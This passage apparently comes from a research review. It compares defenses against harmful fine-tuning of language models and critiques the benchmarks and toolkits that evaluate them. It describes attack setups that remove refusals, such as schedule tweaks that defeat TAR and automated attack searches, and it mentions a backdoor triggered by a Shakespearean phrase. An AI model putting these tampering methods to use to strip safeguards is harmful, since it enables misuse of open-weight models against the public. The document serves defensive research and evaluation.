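Huang and colleagues, who invented Booster, describe failures of this kind as corner cases. That is reasonable for a fine-tuning service, where the provider picks the training code, schedule and seed, and an unlucky combination may be rare. It doesn't suit the open-weight models that RepNoise and TAR were designed for, because there the attacker makes all these choices.

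### Six defenses under longer training

Qi and colleagues tested two defenses on different models and with different measures, so their results don't show which defense is better. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, implemented six defenses on each of four models and attacked them all the same way. They used the original code where it was available, adapted to their models and data.

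The six defenses include Vaccine and Booster. VAA gives extra weight to the refusals that a model forgets most easily. CTRAP and SDD are designed to make a model useless if somebody trains it on harmful data. The sixth, SAM-unlearning, was made to remove dangerous biology knowledge. Zloczower's team adapted it to harmful answers in general, so its results are for a new variant.

For the attack, Zloczower and colleagues trained each model with LoRA for three passes over 9,000 harmful BeaverTails examples, at three learning rates. They saved 21 checkpoints during training and tested each on 1,000 harmful prompts. StrongREJECT scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how useful it was for the harmful request. They also measured general ability with 600 multiple-choice questions.

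This attack is far heavier than the one used for most of the rankings. It trains the model on 27,000 harmful examples, counting repeats, compared with about 2,000 in the Georgia Tech recipe at the usual harmful ratio. Its LoRA scaling is also 16 times as large.

In all 72 runs with a defense, the model was more harmful at the end of training than at release. The average increase was 0.372, with a range of 0.022 to 0.520. A defense that prevented nearly all of the harm would still count as a failure here if its score rose slightly, so comparison with an undefended model is more informative. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended one at 0.528, so ranking those six would be meaningless.

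In most of Zloczower and colleagues' runs, harmfulness rose within the first pass, over the same stretch of training as in the undefended model. Many of the defenses never provided much protection against this attack. Zloczower and colleagues conclude that continued training wears the defenses down, but the attack's overall strength may matter more than the extra passes.

VAA on Zephyr-7B is the clearest exception, with harmfulness never exceeding 0.069 at any learning rate. But its general ability was 0.425 before the attack, compared with 0.664 for the undefended Zephyr, so part of the safety may come from damage to the model. On Qwen3, VAA's harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and fell to 0.241 by the end of the attack at the highest learning rate, while its ability fell from 0.455 to 0.255, roughly what guessing would give. An attacker would gain little from that model, so the defense succeeded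 in a sense, even though the harmfulness score rose.

CTRAP was supposed to cause this sort of collapse in ability, but it didn't on Zephyr. At the highest learning rate, harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521 while ability fell only from 0.574 to 0.501, so the attacker was left with a harmful model that was still fairly capable.

The Vaccine results need more caution. On Llama-2 at the highest learning rate, harmfulness rose from 0.013 to 0.393, but general ability also rose, from 0.451 to 0.537. Harmful training seldom makes a model better at multiple-choice questions, so Vaccine had probably damaged the model and the attack undid some of the damage. Vaccine was designed for models without safety training, but here it was applied to a chat model.

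Zloczower and colleagues also tuned the defenses unevenly. They searched for good configurations of Vaccine, VAA, SDD and SAM-unlearning, but for Booster and CTRAP they took the last checkpoint of a training run. They used one seed, and the 72 runs come from only 24 defended checkpoints. The study is good evidence that none of the six defenses reliably withstands a heavy attack, but much weaker evidence about whether Vaccine is better than Booster. It doesn't show which of those two works better under the milder attacks for which the defenses' inventors reported results.

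### Seven defenses after 100 steps

*INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different threat, in which an attacker edits the weights directly to remove refusals. Its appendix also reports a 100-step harmful fine-tuning attack on Llama-3.2-1B, with results averaged over three seeds. The StrongREJECT score was 0.727 for the undefended model and between 0.705 and 0.790 for the seven defended ones, four of which scored higher (worse) than the undefended model.

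Brugere and colleagues infer that harmful fine-tuning "fails to differentiate defenses" and leave it out of their main comparison. Omitting it was a sensible way to save computing time, but the conclusion is too broad for a test of one attack on one small model. Most of the seven defenses, including INSEP, were not designed to withstand harmful fine-tuning. Booster, the only one they describe as built for that purpose, scored 0.759.

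Booster had also done little better than no defense in Lu's experiments on Llama 3.1 and under Zloczower's strongest attack, but it worked well when Nguyen's team tested it in a setup close to the original. Booster's published lead may therefore hold only for mild attacks, or only in settings close to those its inventors used. Brugere's team ran every defense at its published defaults, so its test can't distinguish between these two explanations.

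The undefended score of 0.727 also suggests that the attack had already removed most of the model's refusals, which tends to make defenses look alike. Scores after 10, 25 and 50 steps would have shown whether any of the seven defenses had at least slowed the loss of refusals.

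## Do shared toolkits make the comparisons reliable?

With a shared toolkit, one team ports each defense once, and everyone else runs the same code on the same data with the same judge. This would remove most of the differences between, for example, Nguyen's and Lu's results for Booster. It would also make a faulty port more damaging, because it would affect every comparison that used the toolkit. Since 2025, researchers have produced three toolkits and one large evaluation under common rules.

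### SafeTuneBed

Hossain and colleagues built SafeTuneBed around three registries, which list the available datasets, training methods and metrics. To add a defense, a researcher writes one training function and lists its settings for each dataset. To run an experiment, they pick an entry from each registry, such as SST2 with a low share of harmful examples for the dataset. All the settings are in ordinary Python files, so anyone can read them and compare two versions line by line.

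As a demonstration, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on seven tasks with 0%, 5% and 30% harmful data. They compared ordinary LoRA with Lisa, Vaccine and Safe LoRA, which repairs a fine-tuned adapter by projecting it back towards the model's original alignment. They give no scores for Safe LoRA in their discussion of the results. Besides the judge's ratings, they report an attack success rate, which is the share of answers that contain no refusal phrase.

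With clean data, Lisa did worse than no defense. Its attack success rate reached 39% on some tasks, while LoRA and Vaccine stayed between 12% and 25%. This is an exception to five teams' earlier finding that Lisa is always safer than ordinary fine-tuning. As the harmful share rose to 30%, the success rate on AdvBench climbed from 13% to over 62% with LoRA, but only from 17% to 49% with Lisa. Vaccine ended between 41% and 58%, and Hossain and colleagues conclude that it converges with LoRA.

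Vaccine's settings may explain that result. Hossain and colleagues set its strength, ρ, to 0.1. Huang's team tried five values for the Booster paper, of which 0.1 was the lowest, and kept ρ = 5. At 0.1, Vaccine may be little more than extra refusal training. Hossain and colleagues also ran Lisa with ρ = 1, which protected much less than ρ = 10 in Ham's search on another model.

Another weakness is that the refusal phrases include "illegal", "OpenAI" and "Hello!", so an answer that greets the user with "Hello!" counts as a refusal. One printed answer to a request for password-cracking software counts as a refusal because it contains "I cannot", although the judge gave it 3 out of 5 for harmfulness. The results also cover general ability but not accuracy on the users' tasks, so they can't show whether Lisa preserves refusals partly because the model learns less.

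### TamperBench

Saad Hossain is also the first author of *TamperBench*, whose developers describe SafeTuneBed as an earlier version of it. They narrowed the focus to open-weight models, so all seven defenses they ported act at the alignment stage. Four are Booster, T-Vaccine, TAR and SDD. Of the other three, CRL trains a model to represent harmful prompts similarly, CTRL rewrites the training data into text that is more predictable to the model, and RSN-Tune retrains only the neurons that matter for refusals.

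The developers search for a strong attack instead of fixing one in advance. For each model and most types of attack, they use the program Optuna to try 40 configurations, with early results guiding later choices. The configurations differ in learning rate, schedule, prompt template, LoRA rank and number of updates (16 to 1,024). After each attack, the developers measure harmfulness with StrongREJECT and general ability with 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. They discard any attack that reduces the model's general ability by more than a tenth and report the most harmful result among the rest.

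Searching over attack settings is a much better test of open-weight defenses than a single fixed attack. Qi's team made an attack on TAR succeed consistently by changing only the learning-rate schedule, and a search would find many such weaknesses without anyone having to suspect them first.

Few of the ported defenses helped. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD at their default settings averaged within 0.04 of the undefended model across the malicious attacks. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models.

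CTRL and T-Vaccine damaged the two Llama models so badly that their MMLU-Pro accuracy fell from around 0.4 to between 0.07 and 0.09, no better than guessing. The limit on lost ability means little for these models because a tenth of 0.08 is between four and five questions out of 560, less than the standard error of the score.

Reporting the worst of 40 attacks also inflates every score. If all 40 configurations were equally strong and differed only by chance, the highest score would be about 2.2 standard deviations above the average. Real configurations differ in strength, so the true effect is smaller. An attacker with the weights can also try 40 times, so the inflated score is a fair measure of this threat. But the developers don't state how many seeds they used, and TAR's advantage of 0.06 might disappear if the search were repeated.

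### How the developers checked their ports

The TamperBench developers describe a check for every port, including the disappointing ones:

| Port | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| T-Vaccine | One result from its paper, Llama-2-7B at p = 0.1 | Harmful score 7% (published: 14.97%), accuracy 91.2% (published: 92.4%) |
| Booster | LoRA attack on Llama-2-7B | StrongREJECT score falls from 0.18 to 0.03 |
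| CTRL | LoRA attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | StrongREJECT score falls from 0.58 to 0.37 |
| TAR | Five attacks from its paper, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Average StrongREJECT score falls from 0.760 to 0.717 |
| CRL | Automated search for jailbreak prompts, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Attack success falls from 15% to 5% |
| SDD | One table from its paper | Similar pattern, but the numbers don't match exactly |
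| RSN-Tune | Fine-tuning on harmless data | No evidence of a benefit from the port or the original code |

Only the T-Vaccine and SDD checks compare a port's results with published numbers. The others mostly test whether the defended model is safer than an undefended one, which is a much easier standard to meet.

The Booster check shows why. Booster trains a model on thousands of refusals and adds a penalty meant to make them last. The developers compared the result with a Llama-2-7B model that apparently had no refusal training. Ordinary alignment on the same refusals would probably have lowered the score too, so a port with a broken penalty could still pass. A better control is Booster with its penalty weight, λ, set to zero. The attack was also mild, since it raised the undefended model's score only to 0.18, whereas the strongest attacks in the main experiments raised every model's score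 above 0.74.

The CRL check involves no fine-tuning. This is reasonable as a test of the port, because CRL was designed to defend against attacks on prompts and internal representations, but the check doesn't show how the port should perform under harmful fine-tuning.

The developers changed the published settings for CTRL and SDD. They cut CTRL's training from 50 passes to five because the longer run destroyed the model's other abilities. They raised SDD's learning rate to 40 times the published value because the original rate had little effect. A change this large suggests that the reimplementation differs from the original in some other way, or that the SDD paper misreports its settings.

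The port of RSN-Tune showed no benefit. The developers also ran the original code and found no benefit there either, so a porting error probably doesn't explain the result. This check is one of the most useful, but it doesn't prove that the port is correct, since a broken port would also have shown no benefit.

The toolkit also contains TAR-V, a second version of TAR taken from the T-Vaccine code. Its training steps simulate a single update of plain gradient descent, instead of the original's 64 updates with the AdamW optimizer. *Targeted Vaccine* (2024), which introduced T-Vaccine, includes TAR among its baselines. Its results tables label those scores only "TAR", but they probably come from this much simpler version.

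### What does matching one number prove?

The T-Vaccine check is the closest thing here to a reproduction, and its two harmful scores differ by eight points. If both tests used 1,000 prompts, the gap is almost six standard errors, so the choice of prompts can't explain it. A different seed might explain it. If the standard deviation across seeds is three points, as assumed earlier, the gap is only 1.8 standard errors, so two runs of the same correct code could plausibly differ this much.

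The same calculation shows that the check can rule out little. If chance can explain eight points, any score from about 6 to 24 counts as a match for the published 14.97, and many faulty ports would score in that range. Fraser and colleagues found a nine-point range across five seeds, which is another reason to distrust a single score, whether or not it matches.

The developers also don't report an undefended score from the same run. Without one, a harmful score of 7% could mean that the port protects the model better than the original did, or that the attack was weaker.

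Copying the original code, as the developers did for TAR and most of T-Vaccine, greatly reduces the risk of a mistake in the algorithm. But the data, prompt template and training program can still differ from the original, which can affect the results. Qi's team found that RepNoise's protection disappeared in a different training program.

Matching the original result at one setting is also weak evidence that a port will match at others. In Booster, an error in scaling the simulated attack step might do no harm with one adapter but ruin the method with another. A port should therefore reproduce results across a range of settings, including those where the method fails. In the original experiments, Booster's harmful score falls and then rises steeply as λ grows. A port that showed the same pattern would be far more convincing than one that matched only the score at the default λ.

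The most sensitive way to check a port against the original code is to compare the two after one training step, without running an attack. The developer runs that step in both versions with the same starting weights, batch of data and seed, then compares the resulting weights. Random variation has had little time to accumulate after one step, so any difference beyond rounding error points to a difference in the code. The developer can then train both versions in full and attack them with several seeds to test the rest of the pipeline.

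### Measuring the whole attack

In *TamperTest*, Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) avoid reimplementing defenses by downloading the defended models that other teams have released. They object to testing a model only before and after an attack, because a defense that lasts 400 updates and one that fails after 50 can end with the same score. So they attack each model for 500 updates and test it every 100.

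At each test they calculate a tamper resistance score, TRS(t) = safety(t) × capability(t), where t is the number of updates so far. Safety is the model's error rate on the WMDP biosecurity questions, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. The tamper resistance integral is the area under this score over the whole attack:

TRI = ∫ TRS(t) dt, from t = 0 to t = T

The published values are all below 1, so Dahlgren and Muhamed evidently divide the area by the length of the attack, T. They multiply the two scores so that a model can't score well by being safe but useless.

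Among the 8-billion-parameter Llama models, the highest score (higher is better) is 0.321, for LAT, which trains a model while disturbing its internal states. The undefended model scores 0.316. RR, which disrupts the model's representations of harmful content, scores 0.297, and TAR scores 0.145 (0.161 in the paper's text).

The first three are too close to rank, especially with only 100 questions per test. When Dahlgren and Muhamed halved the attack's batch size, the undefended model's score fell by 0.022, over four times LAT's lead. They call this stable because the full range across eleven models is much wider, but that range doesn't help compare two defenses that differ by 0.005. The undefended model is also a Llama 3.1, while the defended ones are built on Llama 3.

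TAR's last place is more reliable but easy to misread. Its safety averaged 0.917, so it answered only about 8% of the WMDP questions correctly, far below the 25% expected from guessing. The model must often have failed to give a usable answer, which its low capability score of 0.144 also indicates. A model that guessed every time would have a TRI of about 0.75 × 0.25, or 0.19, which is higher than TAR's. The low score reflects how badly the defense damaged the model and doesn't show that an attacker could easily recover the dangerous knowledge.

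The integral also depends on how the model performed before the attack. Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini has the highest score, 0.358, even though it has no special defense against tampering.

### A survey that reruns the methods

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, took methods from many papers and tested them on models with one to four billion parameters. They moved the methods to a common training library and numerical precision, used the same evaluation scripts within each stage, and kept the main settings from each method's original paper.

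The only one of this report's main defenses that they tested against harmful fine-tuning is Lisa. Training on SST2 with 200 harmful examples among 2,000 gave these results:

| Model | Harmful score, SFT | Harmful score, Lisa | Accuracy, SFT | Accuracy, Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 89.0 | 78.5 | 53.0 | 55.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 90.0 | 77.5 | 53.0 | 53.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 88.5 | 79.5 | 53.0 | 52.8 |

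Lisa lowers the harmful score each time, in line with most earlier results, but the accuracies look suspect. SST2 has two labels, so guessing gives about 50%, and fine-tuned models in other papers exceed 90%. Three different models also have exactly the same undefended accuracy. Either the models never learned the task or the script misread their answers. Li and colleagues conclude that Lisa doesn't sacrifice the user's task, but the models' accuracy without the defense was already too low to test this.

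Li and colleagues tested Vaccine and RepNoise only against attacks that edit weights directly or plant hidden triggers in the embedding layer. Neither defense was designed for such attacks, so failing against them doesn't affect how the two rank against harmful fine-tuning. They set Vaccine's ρ to 2, the value in the example command in its repository.

Their results for SaLoRA are more useful, because Zhang's team had dropped that method after its own port came last. With 5% harmful data, SaLoRA reduced the attack success rate from 96% to 84% on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and from 94% to 88% on Qwen3-4B-Instruct. These small gains suggest that Zhang's poor result for SaLoRA may have come partly from a weak method, not just a bad port.

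Common rules didn't make the scores repeatable. In three separate experiments, Li and colleagues planted the same kind of backdoor, which makes a model comply when a request contains a Shakespearean phrase. Before any repair, it worked on 96%, 64% and 74% of 50 prompts for Llama-3.2-3B, and on 56%, 4% and 8% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. On the Llama model, Antidote appeared to make the backdoor worse, raising its success from 64% to 98%. That change is hardly larger than the gap between two of the unrepaired scores. (Antidote also raised compliance without the phrase from 4% to 88%, which these repeats can't explain.)

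### The four projects side by side

| | SafeTuneBed | TamperBench | TamperTest | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are the ports validated? | No check described | Yes, with checks of very different strength | Not needed, uses released models | No systematic check described |
| Equal tuning for every defense? | No search, settings mostly from earlier papers | No, defaults for all seven and a search for only Booster and TAR-V | No tuning, models as released | No search, original settings |
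| Seeds | 3, spread not reported | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Test size | 150 judged answers per prompt set | 560 ability questions, number of harmful prompts not stated | 100 questions per test | 50 to 100 harmful prompts in most safety tests |
| Checkpoints and raw answers | Code and a few sample answers | Code, no release of either mentioned | Code, starting models already public | Recommend that researchers release checkpoints |

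By the earlier estimate, none of the four projects has enough runs to support a close ranking. Hossain and colleagues come nearest with three seeds, but they don't say whether each seed meant a new training run. Their figure of 150 answers is also doubtful for one of the two prompt sets, since the evaluation set described in the appendix has only about 137 prompts.

The models' raw answers would be the easiest thing to add, and with them anyone could apply a different judge or run a paired test without training any models.

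### Do the toolkits agree with the original papers?

Huang and colleagues presented Booster as an effective defense, but TamperBench found that it did almost nothing at its default settings. A further experiment helps explain the conflict. TamperBench weakened the attack to at most 64 updates, with 2% harmful data, and searched for the Booster settings that resisted it best. It then searched for new attacks against the tuned model, so that Booster couldn't succeed only because its settings suited one attack.

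Against the weakened attack, the tuned Booster lowered the StrongREJECT score from 0.56 to 0.07 for Qwen3-8B but only to 0.41 for Llama-3-8B. Against the full-strength attack, every version scored at least 0.82. Brugere's team had tested Booster only at its defaults, so bad settings could have explained its failure there. The new results suggest that the strength of the attack matters more than the settings. They also show that a tuned Booster can work on a model unlike those its inventors used.

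The developers' search wasn't entirely fair to Booster, because it allowed only one or two passes through the alignment data. This excluded the original recipe, which uses 20.

The toolkit results for TAR support Qi's conclusions more than Tamirisa and colleagues' claim that their method was far more robust than earlier ones. In the TamperBench experiments, the TAR model they released lowered the worst score by 0.12, but its MMLU-Pro accuracy was 0.18, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Part of that loss came from formatting, because the model gave no answer letter in 22% of its responses. Accuracy rose only to 0.24 when a language model graded the full answers instead.

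A toolkit's own ranking can also change. An earlier abstract for *TamperBench* described CRL, under the name Triplet, as "often the most robust and capability-preserving defense". In the later version, CRL's released model averages 0.85 under malicious attacks, the same as the undefended model. The developers don't explain the change.

The choice of judge also affects this result. The 0.85 comes from scoring with GPT-4o-mini. When the developers used a smaller scoring model, CRL averaged 0.70 and the undefended model 0.76, so CRL seemed to help a little. The disagreement is more surprising because the smaller judge was trained on scores produced by the same GPT-4o-mini method.

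### One setup for everybody?

A toolkit could make the field's dependence on one setup worse. SafeTuneBed already takes the 20 epochs, the learning rate of 1e-5 and the 5,000 examples for SST2 from the Georgia Tech papers. It also gives every defense a default configuration for each dataset. Most users will probably keep these defaults, and papers that run Vaccine at ρ = 0.1 would all repeat the same mistake.

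A toolkit's settings are visible and anyone can change them, which is an advantage over private scripts. Readers can see SafeTuneBed's value of ρ because it is written down, whereas Nguyen's team never reports the one it used. But this only helps if somebody checks the settings, and people may scrutinize a respected toolkit's defaults less than choices that researchers have to defend in their own papers.

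Searching over attacks is a better answer, because a defense then has to withstand many configurations, but some choices are still shared. All the harmful fine-tuning attacks in TamperBench use the same harmful dataset, and the main results use one judge. A sensible compromise would be to keep the ports fixed, since each algorithm has only one correct version, and to vary the data, judge and models between papers.

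So far, too few papers use the toolkits for either the danger or the benefit to be large. Nguyen's, Lu's and Ham's teams all published in 2026 and each ran baselines in its own setup, though TamperBench only appeared in February of that year. Dahlgren and Muhamed write that no standardized benchmark exists, and cite neither SafeTuneBed nor TamperBench. A team that switched to TamperBench would also lack some baselines, because the seven defenses in its paper don't include RepNoise or SafeInstr, and include Vaccine only as the T-Vaccine variant.
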